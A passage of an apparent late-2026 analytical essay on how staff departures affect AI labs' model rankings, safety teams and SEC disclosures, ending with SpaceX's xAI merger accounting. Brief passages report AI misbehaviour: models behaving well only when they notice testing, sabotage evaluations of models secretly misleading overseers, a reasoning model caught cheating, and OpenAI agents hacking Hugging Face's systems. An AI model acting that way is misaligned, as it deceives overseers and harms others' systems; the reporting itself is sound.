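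The main problem seems to have started before any of these people left. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the delays came from giving too little priority to coding. One of them dated the mistake to the summer of 2025, when Google was focused on protecting its search business and beating OpenAI at chat. By the time managers realised how much coding mattered, rivals were months ahead.

Falling behind then became a reason to leave. Employees told Nolan that colleagues were frustrated about trailing other labs, and that some wanted to join OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. Several people resigned over an agreement that let the Pentagon use Gemini, and one engineer described months of 60-hour weeks. Shazeer's departure can't have caused a mistake that Google made a year earlier, but the exits could still have made the delays worse, because fewer experienced people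 remained to fix them.

Jumper's departure should matter even less for Gemini, because he was known for work on proteins. The loss of reinforcement learning specialists was less publicised but may be more serious. SemiAnalysis wrote in August that most of Gemini's best ones had recently left. Labs now rely heavily on reinforcement learning to improve coding and reasoning, where Google was weakest.

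Shazeer had also left Google once before, in 2021, to found the start-up Character.AI, and he returned in 2024. While he was away, OpenAI overtook Google with ChatGPT, but Google also built its first Gemini models, so that absence doesn't show how much Google depended on him.

Lack of money or chips can't easily explain the slip. Google planned to spend $205 billion in 2026, according to a CNBC report quoted in The Week's *Google* (2026), and it designs its own AI chips. The lab also kept releasing models, launching two versions of Gemini 4 by mid-November. Artificial Analysis wrote that Google was continuing to speed up its releases, though the second version was only slightly more capable than the first. Google was already training Gemini 4 in August, so the people who left that summer may have contributed to it.

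### Whether xAI overtook Google

On the evidence from Artificial Analysis, xAI overtook Google in the summer of 2026. On 8 July, Grok 4.5 scored higher than every available Gemini model. Nine days later, six labs, including SpaceXAI but not Google, had a model above 50 on the Intelligence Index. In August, Artificial Analysis co-founder Micah Hill-Smith told Nolan that Google's strongest released model also trailed models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and at least one Chinese lab.

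These rankings all come from one company. Epoch AI's scores up to mid-June had Gemini 3.1 Pro about six points ahead of xAI's best model, but they predate Grok 4.5, so they don't contradict the later ranking. The comparison also covers only models that customers could use. Google was still testing Gemini 3.5 Pro, so its strongest released model at the time was Gemini 3.6 Flash, from its line of smaller models.

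Even with those limits, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a lab's position depends mainly on keeping its early engineers. xAI had lost every founder except Musk. Google still employed Dean and had lost Shazeer only about three weeks earlier, too recently to have much effect on models it had already released. In August SemiAnalysis predicted that SpaceXAI and Meta would both pass Google in model quality by the end of the year, and they had already passed it on the Intelligence Index.

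### Meta after Tulloch left

Andrew Tulloch's departure from Meta became public on 9 September 2026. He had come from the start-up Thinking Machines and worked in TBD lab, which is led by Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang and is central to Meta's attempt to catch up in AI. According to *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026), he delayed leaving until Meta launched its Muse family of models and its new assistant on 8 September.

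Meta was improving quickly when he left. Its Muse Spark model scored 154.6 on Epoch AI's index in April, about half a point below Google's best. A newer version scored 51 on the Intelligence Index in July, tied with the Chinese lab Z AI and behind four other labs. In August, Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) placed Meta back among the leading labs after a long time in the second tier.

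Meta's recovery is an example of learning by hiring. The company had years of experience with its Llama models, but it put newcomers such as Wang and Tulloch at the centre of its new effort. It also had plenty of computing power and spent heavily on the project, so the newcomers were not the only reason for the recovery.

Tulloch left less than three months ago, too recently to judge the effect. The models Meta launched that week include whatever he contributed, so the first real test will be the next generation. He waited for the launch, which gave Meta time to hand over his work and meant he did not leave mid-project. His departure should therefore be less disruptive than the sudden losses in the studies of scientists and inventors.

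### Anthropic, where the founders stayed

Judging by its October 2026 filing, Anthropic has kept all seven co-founders. InterCapital, an investment site, lists them as Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Jack Clark and Chris Olah. Guo and colleagues count an eighth, Benjamin Mann, who was still at the company in early 2026.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place on the Intelligence Index in June 2026, and in August Anthropic held the top two places. On Epoch AI's index, Fable 5 was nearly level with GPT-5.5 Pro, OpenAI's most capable model at the time. Anthropic's founders, who have been together since before the company existed, may deserve some of the credit, but these rankings don't show why the models did well.

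But Anthropic had the same founders when it was behind. In July 2025 its best model scored four points lower than OpenAI's and xAI's, the lowest of the four labs in the table, and in November it was still almost four points behind Google's. OpenAI had lost Anthropic's founders and then many of its other leaders, yet it was ahead of Anthropic for most of those years.

Keeping its founders may have helped Anthropic in ways that took time to show, because they have had more than five years to build up what Jaravel and colleagues call team-specific capital. One company is not enough to test this, and several other things changed there over the same period.

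Anthropic kept its founders and hired experienced people from its rivals, including Schulman and Jumper, and its technical staff more than doubled each year. It also gained access to far more computing power, some of it from SpaceX, whose AI lab had lost its founders. Anthropic came to rely on SpaceX's chips, and PitchBook, a financial data company, estimated that an emergency move away from them would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion.

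Success also makes people more likely to stay. Anthropic's co-founders own roughly equal shares of a company whose value has risen enormously, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. They might have left if Anthropic had done as badly in 2025 as xAI did. They had also chosen one another when they left OpenAI, which probably made a later split less likely than at a company whose founders barely knew each other.

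### What the rankings can't detect

None of these labs collapsed after its early engineers left, but a departure could delay a lab by several months without showing clearly in the rankings. The best score on Epoch AI's index has been rising by about 14 points a year, so a three-month delay would leave a lab about 3.5 points behind where it would have been. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for a single model is often much wider. For GPT-5.5, it runs from 156.4 to 165.9, or about eight months of progress. Part of this uncertainty probably affects all models in the same way, which would make comparisons between labs more precise than the ranges suggest, but a delay of a few weeks would still be undetectable.

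Labs also release major models only every few months. If an engineer's departure slows one training run and colleagues then learn the job, the lab may recover before its next release. The departure could waste weeks of expensive computing without affecting the released models' scores.

A lab's rank also depends on which tests are used. Both companies that changed places in 2026 did so largely because of coding. Google gave it too little priority, and SpaceXAI brought in a company that specialised in it. The Intelligence Index gives a lot of weight to coding and agentic work, in which a model carries out a long task with software tools. A lab that lost its experts in another area, such as protein science, could fall badly behind there and still keep its rank.

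At Google and xAI, management decisions explain the timing better than departures do. But management is hard to separate from know-how, because deciding what to work on takes research taste. If Google had no one who could have persuaded its leaders in 2025 that coding would matter so much, it was missing important knowledge before anyone well known resigned.

A lab could learn more from its own records by checking whether its engineers took longer to diagnose failed runs, or more often repeated experiments that had already failed, after a colleague left. No frontier lab is known to have published such a comparison.

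## Departures from safety teams

Safety teams look for ways a model could cause harm and try to prevent them. They test for dangerous abilities, study what happens inside the network (interpretability) and work on getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend (alignment). A lab could lose most of its safety expertise without falling in capability rankings, because the rankings don't measure how carefully a lab tests its models.

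Safety work depends on tacit knowledge, much as model training does. When a senior safety researcher leaves, the lab may also lose that person's influence over releases, and the safety team may lose staff and computing power that nobody else can defend. Better handover notes would help preserve the knowledge but would do little to protect the influence or resources.

### Know-how, standing and resources

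Safety teams' know-how includes methods for testing models, tools for interpreting them and memories of past incidents. Researchers publish a good deal of it. For example, Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026, was first author on a public 2024 paper that explains how sabotage evaluations work. These evaluations test whether a model can secretly mislead or undermine the people overseeing it.

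Knowing when to believe a good result is harder to pass on. Jacob Coxon, another researcher who left Anthropic, said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that models knowing they are being tested is "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". If a model behaves well only because it has noticed the test, its score is misleading, and someone has to recognise when this happens.

Standing here means the ability to get a release delayed. A co-founder with doubts about a model can take them straight to the chief executive, while a new researcher may have to write a report and hope that someone senior reads it. The expert testers who had doubts about OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update had know-how but lacked standing. A lab can replace some personal standing with a rule, such as requiring a particular official to approve every release, but managers can later change the rule.

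Safety teams also compete for staff and computing power with teams whose work brings in revenue. A senior person who keeps asking for the resources a company promised can hold it to that promise. After that person leaves, the promise may lapse without anyone formally withdrawing it.

Suppose a lab normally spends six weeks testing a model, and its head of testing resigns. If the next round takes eight weeks and still misses a fault that the old team would have caught, the lab has lost know-how. If the remaining staff can run every test but managers release the model after two weeks, the testing team has lost standing. If the team gets six weeks but can run only half the tests because another project has taken its chips, it has lost resources.

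Outsiders rarely see this much detail, and the signs they do see can have other causes.

| Loss | What outsiders might notice | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Know-how | The lab repeats a kind of incident it had dealt with before, or stops publishing a line of research | Newer models are harder to test, or the lab has found a better approach |
| Standing | Testing gets shorter, or the lab weakens its written commitments | Testing tools have improved, or rivals are moving faster |
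| Resources | A team shrinks or closes, or a promised budget never arrives | The lab has moved the work to other teams |

The order of events helps to separate these explanations, because a departure can't have caused a change that began before it.

### OpenAI's dissolved teams

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team, announced in mid-May 2024 that they were leaving. Within days OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other research groups.

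Leike went to Anthropic and criticised OpenAI for focusing on "shiny products" over safety, according to Fortune. He also wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power, and people familiar with the team told reporters that it never received the 20% it had been promised. The shortage came before the resignations and the team's closure, and it was one of the reasons Leike resigned.

Sutskever was an early core contributor by any definition, but he had probably lost much of his standing by the time he resigned. He and other directors had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and he left the board when Altman returned within a week. Leike joined in 2021, after GPT-3 was released, but he helped develop the training on human feedback that turned such models into useful assistants.

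OpenAI then put John Schulman, who was about as well qualified as anyone, in charge of its alignment research. He left for Anthropic less than three months later, saying he wanted to concentrate on alignment.

Another OpenAI team, AGI Readiness, advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can. OpenAI disbanded the team in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. Brundage had been at OpenAI since 2018, but he worked on policy, so he took little knowledge of how to train models with him. Lilian Weng, who had led OpenAI's safety systems team, left the following month after almost seven years.

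OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. *The Safety Exodus*, an online article relaying a report by the newsletter Platformer, describes it as a seven-person unit created in September 2024 to help ensure that AGI benefits humanity. Its leader, Josh Achiam, stayed at OpenAI as chief futurist and the other members took other jobs there, so the company kept their knowledge. It no longer had a group with time set aside for that work, though seven people in a company of thousands probably never had much power to delay a release.

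### xAI after Jimmy Ba

Jimmy Ba, the co-founder in charge of safety at xAI, announced on 10 February 2026 that he was leaving. He was an early core contributor, unlike the other safety researchers whose resignations made news that year. According to Nolan, he wrote that he would "continue to stay close as a friend of the team", so his former colleagues may still have been able to ask him for help.

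xAI had little safety work to lose. It had only "two or three" people working on safety in January, according to a Washington Post report cited by WIRED. In a group that small, one resignation could remove a third or half of the know-how.

The company's best-known safety failures happened while Ba was still there, so his departure can't explain them. Its chatbot, Grok, praised Hitler in the summer of 2025. Late that year it began producing sexualised images of women and children, which spread widely on X, Musk's social network. At least 37 US attorneys general demanded that xAI do more to protect people.

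By May, xAI had expanded an agreement with the White House to allow tests of its models before release. At least one part of its safety work therefore improved after its safety lead left, though pressure from governments is a more likely reason than anything to do with Ba.

### Google DeepMind and the limits of standing

*Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of trying to influence a lab from inside. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at the lab, describes spending several months trying to stop Google from letting the Pentagon use its Gemini models without restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Opposing this contract took the same kind of influence as opposing the release of a model.

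Turner thought Google wouldn't care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, because its teams depended on "a few hard-to-replace stars". So he focused on Jeff Dean, then the company's chief scientist, who had signed a pledge in 2018 never to support killer robots. About 250 colleagues signed Turner's petition to Dean. Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight arrangements, which military and surveillance lawyers praised. He sent it to DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. By Turner's account, they did nothing with it before Google signed the deal, which became public at the end of April.

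Dean publicly supported Anthropic in its court case against the Pentagon, but Turner doesn't think he used his influence to stop Google's agreement. Turner acknowledges that readers can't verify his descriptions of private conversations, and he may not know everything Dean did. If he is right, a highly respected person inside a lab offers no protection unless they are willing to use their influence. Dean left Google in August, so its remaining safety researchers have one fewer senior person to appeal to.

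Turner resigned from Google DeepMind after Google signed an AI deal with the Pentagon. OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026) attributes his decision to ethical concerns and failed internal efforts to add safeguards. He had joined DeepMind from a research post at the University of California, Berkeley, long after the lab built its first systems.

A reorganisation can reduce a team's standing even if everyone stays. In the summer of 2026 Google was moving its 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind into its global affairs department, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. Critics fear that the team will have less access and independence, and will be less able to detect threats. The team could keep all its expertise and still learn about a dangerous model too late to act.

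Two more DeepMind researchers, Josh Engels and Bilal Chughtai, resigned in September. *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that Chughtai warned that AI may be advancing faster than alignment research, and that Engels warned that advanced systems could cause serious harm in five years. Engels worked on interpretability as a PhD student before joining DeepMind, according to *Joshua Engels (Josh)*, a profile by MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. At DeepMind he worked on post-training and on stress tests of alignment. The people who inherit his tests may miss his experience of running them, though he did not take with him any knowledge of how DeepMind began.

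Google had a related dispute five years earlier. Samy Bengio, a research manager who had overseen its AI ethics group, resigned in April 2021 after the company ousted the group's two leaders, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, according to *Google AI research manager quits after two ousted from group* (Grant, Eidelson and Bass, 2021). In about four months, the group had lost both leaders and the manager who could represent it to senior management.

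### Anthropic's departures in 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February, warning that "the world is in peril" (CNN, 2026). He had joined in 2023, two years after the company started. In his resignation letter, he listed defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism that he had helped deploy. Those defences still work without him, but people will look for new ways around them, and his successors will have to judge which attempts are serious.

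In September, Benton (2026) wrote in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that he was joining METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. He argued that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. If so, a safety team may lack resources even if its leaders stay.

Coxon's resignation on 8 September attracted far more attention, with over 115 million views of his announcement, but he didn't work on safety. He wrote that he had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, so he can't have taken much knowledge of its early systems. He also left the AI industry, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026), so no rival gained what he knew.

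Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic, told Axios that he hadn't seen the company compromise on safety to keep up with its competitors. He worried that it might do so later, since a company under pressure to race may "skip steps in the oversight process".

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and said that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). State of AI adds that Hubinger considers the risk from current models low, a caveat that most headlines left out.

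His admission also means that no lab has a solution to lose. For problems like this one, the main loss is research taste, which matters most when a lab has no proven method. Someone who joined two years ago may have as much research taste as a founder, so whether a departing safety researcher was an early core contributor matters much less here than it does for knowledge of a lab's original systems.

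### Testing times, policies and papers

The time OpenAI spends testing its models before release is the closest thing to a measure of its safety teams' lost standing. The company tested GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it in March 2023. In May 2024, its staff compressed the tests for GPT-4o into about a week, according to the Washington Post. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that some testers had only days to examine OpenAI's newest models. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation.

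The dates don't fit well with a loss of standing as the cause, although this looks like the pattern it would produce. OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Sutskever announced his departure, so the shortened tests came while both Superalignment leaders were still at OpenAI. The later exits of Brundage and Weng could have made it easier to keep tests short, but nobody outside OpenAI can separate the effect of those exits from that of competition.

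Shorter tests aren't always worse. GPT-4 was new to everyone, and a team that has written good automated tests can rerun them quickly. But one person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. A test lasting a few days would probably miss such abilities unless the testers already knew where to look, and experienced staff take that knowledge with them when they leave.

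Safety policies are easier to check because labs publish them. In April 2025, about six months after closing its AGI Readiness team, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards a model needs before release. The new version lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protections.

However, Anthropic loosened its own policy in February 2026 with all its co-founders still in place. It dropped a promise to hold back more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Co-founder Jared Kaplan told Time that it made little sense to keep such promises alone while competitors raced ahead. Sharma had resigned about two weeks earlier, but a rewrite this large takes longer to prepare. Since a lab that kept its founders made a similar change to one that had lost many of them, competition explains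 both changes better than departures do.

Published research is a poor guide to what a team has lost, because papers that come out soon after a departure can make a lab look stronger than it is. In June 2024, weeks after the Superalignment team closed, OpenAI published a substantial paper on interpretability that listed Sutskever and Leike among its authors. They had evidently done the work before they left.

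OpenAI kept producing safety research after that backlog had cleared. In March 2025, for example, its researchers showed that they could often catch a reasoning model cheating by having another model read its written reasoning. But a count of papers wouldn't show what the dissolved team would have found with its 20% of the computing power, and labs choose which results to publish.

No lab is known to have published figures from before and after a senior exit that would settle these questions, such as hours of testing per model or the share of computing power used for safety. It is also too early to compare such figures for DeepMind and Anthropic, because the resignations there happened less than three months ago, in September 2026.

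### Where safety researchers go

When a researcher leaves a lab, another organization often benefits. When Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, he said his new team would work on how people can supervise AI systems that are better than they are at a task, which had been one of Superalignment's main subjects. OpenAI lost his judgment, but the research continued at a company more willing to support it, which may have been better for the public.

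Others have gone to organisations that don't build frontier models. Gebru founded a research institute, Mitchell joined Hugging Face, and Brundage started an institute that promotes independent audits of AI companies. METR, which Benton is joining, has investigated an incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face's systems. When an outside body writes up such an incident, every lab can learn from it, whereas knowledge held only within one company might be lost when the few people who handled the incident leave. At least one researcher has moved in the other direction, from METR to OpenAI, to study whether AI systems are starting to speed up their own development.

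Researchers can take their methods with them in this way, but they lose their standing inside the company when they leave. Benton can no longer raise an objection in a meeting before Anthropic releases a model. Outsiders have to rely on publicity, or on regulators and investors, who usually hear about a problem later than staff do. *Joe Benton Quits Anthropic Safety Team* (Mehta, 2026) reports that Benton has called for incident reporting, minimum safety standards and independent evaluations. He presumably wants these rules because outsiders lack access and influence, and the rules would give them some of both.

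Steven Adler, a safety researcher who resigned from OpenAI in 2024, and Page Hedley, a policy adviser who left in 2019, founded Guidelight AI Standards, a non-profit funded by private donors. In May 2026, Guidelight, Encode AI, The Midas Project and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology published a letter to prospective investors in SpaceX, which had merged with xAI and was preparing to raise up to $75 billion. The signatories warned of "unpriced risks" from xAI's safety record, according to WIRED.

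They asked SpaceX to disclose whether xAI would keep developing frontier models, since it had just agreed to sell much of its computing capacity to Anthropic. If so, they wanted it to publish a safety and governance plan. They pointed to xAI's tiny safety staff, the scandals over Grok and its failure to publish detailed plans for managing risks such as cyber attacks, as is standard in the industry. Hedley told WIRED that xAI's safety practices were the worst of any frontier developer "nearly across the board". SpaceX and xAI didn't immediately respond to WIRED's request for comment. The release of Grok 4.5 in July showed that xAI was still developing frontier models.

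Neither founder had worked at xAI, and much of the letter's evidence was already public, but they added a sense of what normal safety work at a frontier lab looks like. Without that, an investor can't tell whether two or three safety staff is a small number. Adler also told WIRED that labs are under great pressure to deal with safety issues quickly, which often works, but that there are some classes of problem "you just can't handle on a just-in-time basis". An outsider would find that hard to learn from published documents.

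Guidelight wants to turn this experience into common standards that labs can follow and that investors, journalists and policymakers can understand. If it succeeds, some of the founders' tacit knowledge will become explicit and remain available after they leave. But their knowledge goes out of date. Hedley knows how a lab behaves under pressure, but he left OpenAI before it built GPT-3, so he has no inside experience of testing a model like Grok.

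## What company filings show and leave out

The signatories of the letter to SpaceX's prospective investors wanted facts that companies usually keep private. US securities law requires companies to disclose some of them. Before selling shares to the public, a company files a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Once its shares are trading, it files annual and quarterly reports, plus a short notice called Form 8-K after certain events. Investors can sue if a registration statement is misleading about a material fact, meaning one that a reasonable investor would probably want to know.

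Most of the rules on what company filings must contain are numbered items in the SEC's Regulation S-K. None of these items mentions tacit knowledge, but several could apply to the loss of an engineer who has it.

### Risk factors and headcounts

Item 105 requires a company to discuss the material factors that make its shares "speculative or risky". It discourages warnings that could apply to any business, and requires a company that includes them to put them at the end, under the heading "General Risk Factors". Almost any company could write that it depends on skilled staff, so on a strict reading a lab should explain what is unusual about its own dependence or move the sentence to the end. But Item 105 is about what could go wrong, so a lab can largely comply by warning that it might lose important engineers, without listing those it has already lost.

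Since 2020, Item 101(c) has required companies to describe their "human capital resources", including the number of employees and any measures that managers focus on, such as staff retention, to the extent that these are material to understanding the business. If a lab's managers track the retention rate of its training engineers, the lab might have to publish that rate. The rule gives a lab that has never worked out its truck factor no reason to start, and perhaps a slight reason not to, because it has nothing to publish until it does. A company-wide retention rate would also count every employee equally, so it could look healthy even if everyone who understood the training software had left.

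### Research scientists and senior officers

Item 401(c) of the SEC's Regulation S-K requires a company to identify employees who aren't executive officers but who make, or are expected to make, "significant contributions" to the business, and to give their backgrounds as it would for executives. Its examples are "production managers, sales managers, or research scientists". Someone who wrote most of a lab's training software would seem to qualify.

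However, the item exempts companies that were already filing regular reports with the SEC. Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta therefore don't have to name anyone under it, while SpaceX and Anthropic had to consider it when they first filed. The exemption also lets a company leave its list unchanged if an engineer named in its S-1 resigns a year after it goes public.

The item covers only people who work for the company when it files. By the time SpaceX submitted its first draft to the SEC on 30 March 2026, all eleven of xAI's co-founders other than Elon Musk had left, eight of them since early January.

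Under Item 5.02 of Form 8-K, a listed company has four business days to report the departure of a director or certain senior officers. These officers are the chief executive, the president, the heads of finance, accounting and operations, and the other executives whose pay the company has to report individually, normally its three best-paid. A chief scientist doesn't qualify by title alone, so Jeff Dean's job at Google DeepMind didn't put him on the list. An executive at a subsidiary counts only if they help make policy for the parent company. In any case, neither xAI nor SpaceX had listed its shares when the founders left, so neither had to file an 8-K.

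Companies must file a Form 8-K only for events on a fixed list, so a resignation that isn't on the list doesn't trigger a report, however important. Nasdaq, where SpaceX listed and Anthropic has applied to list, more broadly requires companies to disclose material information promptly. But a company first has to decide that one engineer's resignation is material, which may be easy for someone as famous as Dean. Most early engineers are unknown to investors, so their departures are easier to leave out, and investors are less likely to hear about them elsewhere.

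### Why a team is not an asset

When the text of a filing leaves out the loss of engineers' knowledge, the accounts rarely show it either. Under US accounting standards, a company normally treats research salaries and staff training as expenses in the period when it incurs them. A lab that recruited and trained its own engineers therefore has no asset on its balance sheet for what they know, so it has nothing to write down when they leave.

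An acquisition changes this only slightly. The buyer has to list the acquired assets at fair value, including patents, software and brand names that the seller never recorded. Under Topic 805 of the US accounting standards, the buyer can list an intangible asset if it could sell or license the asset separately, or if the asset comes from a contract or other legal right. An assembled workforce meets neither condition, so its value goes into goodwill, the part of the price that the buyer can't assign to separately identified assets.

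Topic 805 also defines an assembled workforce narrowly, as a group of existing employees whom the buyer doesn't have to hire and train. The definition excludes their "intellectual capital", the specialised knowledge and experience they bring to the job. Even if the buyer paid mainly for that knowledge, it is included in goodwill too, unless it is already part of a technology recorded as an asset.

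When a company buys a group of assets that doesn't amount to a business, no goodwill arises, and accounting standards let it record specially trained employees as a separate asset. If it bought a business instead, the value of the same employees would be included in goodwill. This difference could matter in a licence-and-hire deal, in which a large company licenses a start-up's technology and hires its key staff without buying the start-up.

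### How a write-down can disappear

A company has to check its goodwill for impairment at least once a year and write it down if it is worth less than the books show. It also has to check between the yearly tests if an event makes it more likely than not that part of the business is worth less than its book value. Topic 350, the standard on goodwill, includes "changes in management, key personnel, strategy, or customers" among its examples of such events.

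The loss of key people is therefore a listed warning sign, but no single event on the list obliges a company to do the full calculation. Managers weigh each event against everything else they know. The rules for chips, data centres and other long-lived equipment have a separate list, which doesn't include the loss of key personnel.

The calculation compares the book value of a whole reporting unit with its fair value. A reporting unit is a business segment or a part one level below it. For example, an invented company buys an AI lab for $10 billion, of which $6 billion is goodwill. It already owns a network business with a book value of $20 billion and a fair value of $35 billion. The lab's core team then leaves, and the lab's fair value falls to $6 billion.

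| Reporting unit | Book value | Fair value before | Fair value after | Write-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab alone | $10bn | $10bn | $6bn | $4bn |
| Network alone | $20bn | $35bn | $35bn | None |
| Lab and network together | $30bn | $45bn | $41bn | None |

If the lab is its own unit, the company has to write off $4 billion. If the lab and the network form one unit, the company writes off nothing, because their combined value of $41 billion exceeds their book value of $30 billion. The lab could then become worthless without causing a write-down, since the network alone is worth more than $30 billion.

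The boundaries between a company's units depend on how it manages its businesses and which separate figures its managers review, so it can't draw them wherever it likes. But a buyer that wants its new engineers to work closely with its existing ones has an honest reason to merge the teams, and the merged unit's figures may then hide the loss.

### The complaint about SpaceX

SpaceX's sale of shares in June 2026 raised all of these questions. SpaceX had taken over xAI on 2 February, and seven of xAI's co-founders left over the next two months. SpaceX listed on 12 June after raising $75 billion. Four days later, SOC Investment Group, which advises union-affiliated pension funds, complained in a letter to SEC chairman Paul Atkins and the other commissioners.

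According to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026), SOC objected that SpaceX's amended S-1 of 3 June didn't disclose that most of xAI's co-founders had left. SpaceX also left out Musk's March post about rebuilding xAI from the foundations. SOC argued that the departures and the post could justify testing xAI's assets for impairment, and it found no sign in the filing that SpaceX had considered doing so.

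SOC pointed specifically to the note on subsequent events, in which a company describes important events after the date of its accounts. SpaceX had used the note to discuss the completion of the xAI deal. The accounting standard's own examples of such events include a merger, the settlement of a lawsuit and the loss of a factory in a fire, but not the loss of employees with essential operating knowledge. The list isn't complete, though, and a company has to disclose any later event if leaving it out would make the accounts misleading.

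SpaceX warned investors in its *S-1/A#2*, the version SOC criticised, that a tight labour market had already made it harder to recruit engineers, "particularly with respect to our AI segment". It added that "continued turnover" could hurt morale and create other problems as it tried to expand its AI business. The company also mentioned "changes in personnel" as part of the continuing work of integrating its AI operations, as Bloomberg Government noted.

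Readers can infer from the word "continued" that people were already leaving, but not that they included nearly all of the lab's founders. SpaceX could have written the same passage if eleven junior programmers had been leaving instead. The only past losses that the staff passage specifically describes are of new employees, who went to other companies before SpaceX had benefited from recruiting and training them.

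Readers also couldn't safely draw conclusions from the omission. SpaceX cautioned at the start of its risk factors that it mentioned past events only as examples, and that readers shouldn't take them as a statement of which risks had or hadn't already occurred.

The share counts give weaker evidence of departures. Employees usually forfeit restricted stock units, which are promises of future shares, if they leave before the units vest. Between 31 March and 11 May, employees forfeited units covering about 10.1 million shares, or about 8% of the units outstanding at the end of March. Those shares were worth about $1.4 billion at the offering price of $135. But the figures combine SpaceX's own share plans with those it inherited from xAI, so they don't show which business people were leaving or what they knew.

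Investors got much more detail about how SpaceX plans to keep Musk. He receives one billion restricted shares only if SpaceX reaches a series of market values and establishes a permanent colony of at least a million people on Mars while he still works there. SEC rules require this sort of detail about top executives' pay, but nothing similar about the engineers who run a training cluster.

### Whether the omission mattered

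The strongest argument for SOC's position is how much SpaceX was spending on AI. By SpaceX's figures, AI accounted for 61% of the company's capital spending in 2025 and 76% in the first quarter of 2026. The AI segment lost $6.4 billion in 2025, more than the $4.4 billion that the satellite internet business earned. SpaceX also planned to spend some of the new money on computing power for AI. Someone buying shares had good reason to care that the people who built xAI's first models would not be there to use it.

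The exits, however, were already public. Reporters had covered them for months, and Musk had posted his remark on his own social network. US courts treat a fact as material if it would significantly change the "total mix" of information available to investors, and repeating well-known news usually changes it less. But many investors don't follow AI news, and a prospectus is supposed to bring the important facts together in one place.

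SOC was a critic of SpaceX and owned none of its stock. It had already cautioned investors about buying the shares and had asked the SEC in May to examine the company's disclosures and the independence of its auditor. The complaint could still be correct, and anyone can check it by comparing the filing with the record of departures. But the letter arrived after the shares had been sold in the offering, too late to help the buyers.

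xAI's later recovery doesn't settle the matter either. By August its newest model was level with OpenAI's best, so an investor who had stayed away because of the exits would have overestimated the damage to the models. Materiality depends on what a reasonable investor would have wanted to know in June, and the recovery was still to come.

SOC's complaint about the wording therefore seems fair, even if a court might not find that SpaceX broke the law. One more sentence giving the number of co-founders who had left since the merger would have addressed most of this complaint without revealing anything new to competitors. The complaint about impairment is weaker because it holds only if the accounts included an asset that could be written down.

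### Whether the merger created goodwill

The deal valued xAI at $250 billion, according to Bloomberg Government. An ordinary acquisition at that price would probably have produced enormous goodwill. But Musk controlled both companies, and accountants treat such a deal as an internal reorganisation.

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) confirms that the company accounted for both its merger with xAI and xAI's March 2025 purchase of X as transactions between companies under common control. Under those rules, the buyer records the other company's assets at their existing book values. Any difference between those values and the price goes into shareholders' equity, so the merger created no new goodwill.

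The standard required SpaceX to account for the deal without an arm's-length valuation. Without this rule, an owner could inflate the value of a company's assets by selling the company to another one he controlled. Development Corporate's *The Common Control Troika* criticizes the deal as a financial roll-up that let SpaceX avoid such a valuation.

Goodwill from an older purchase can survive such a merger. Musk bought Twitter, now X, from outside shareholders in 2022, and that deal could have left some goodwill on the books, but it would represent the social network. xAI hired its founders and early engineers and paid them salaries, so the accounts put little or no value on their know-how, and there was little or nothing to reduce when they left. SpaceX might still have had to test other assets, such as equipment it no longer expected to use fully, but a mass departure of staff isn't on the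 list of warning signs for those assets.

Under the same treatment, SpaceX recast its accounts for earlier years as if the companies had always been one. The historical figures therefore show the AI segment as a continuous business from 2023 to March 2026, although almost the whole founding team left in that time.

Cursor is a different case, because SpaceX bought it from outside owners. In June, SpaceX estimated that buying Cursor would take about 444 million shares at the offering price, or $60 billion. A coding company is unlikely to own equipment worth nearly that much, so SpaceX has probably assigned much of the price to software, customer relationships and goodwill. It may therefore record billions of dollars for the team that helped rebuild its models and almost nothing for the team that built the first ones, simply because it bought one team and inherited the other.

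If many of Cursor's engineers leave, SpaceX will have to consider whether its goodwill has lost value. Any write-down will depend partly on what else is in the same reporting unit.

### What the SEC asked

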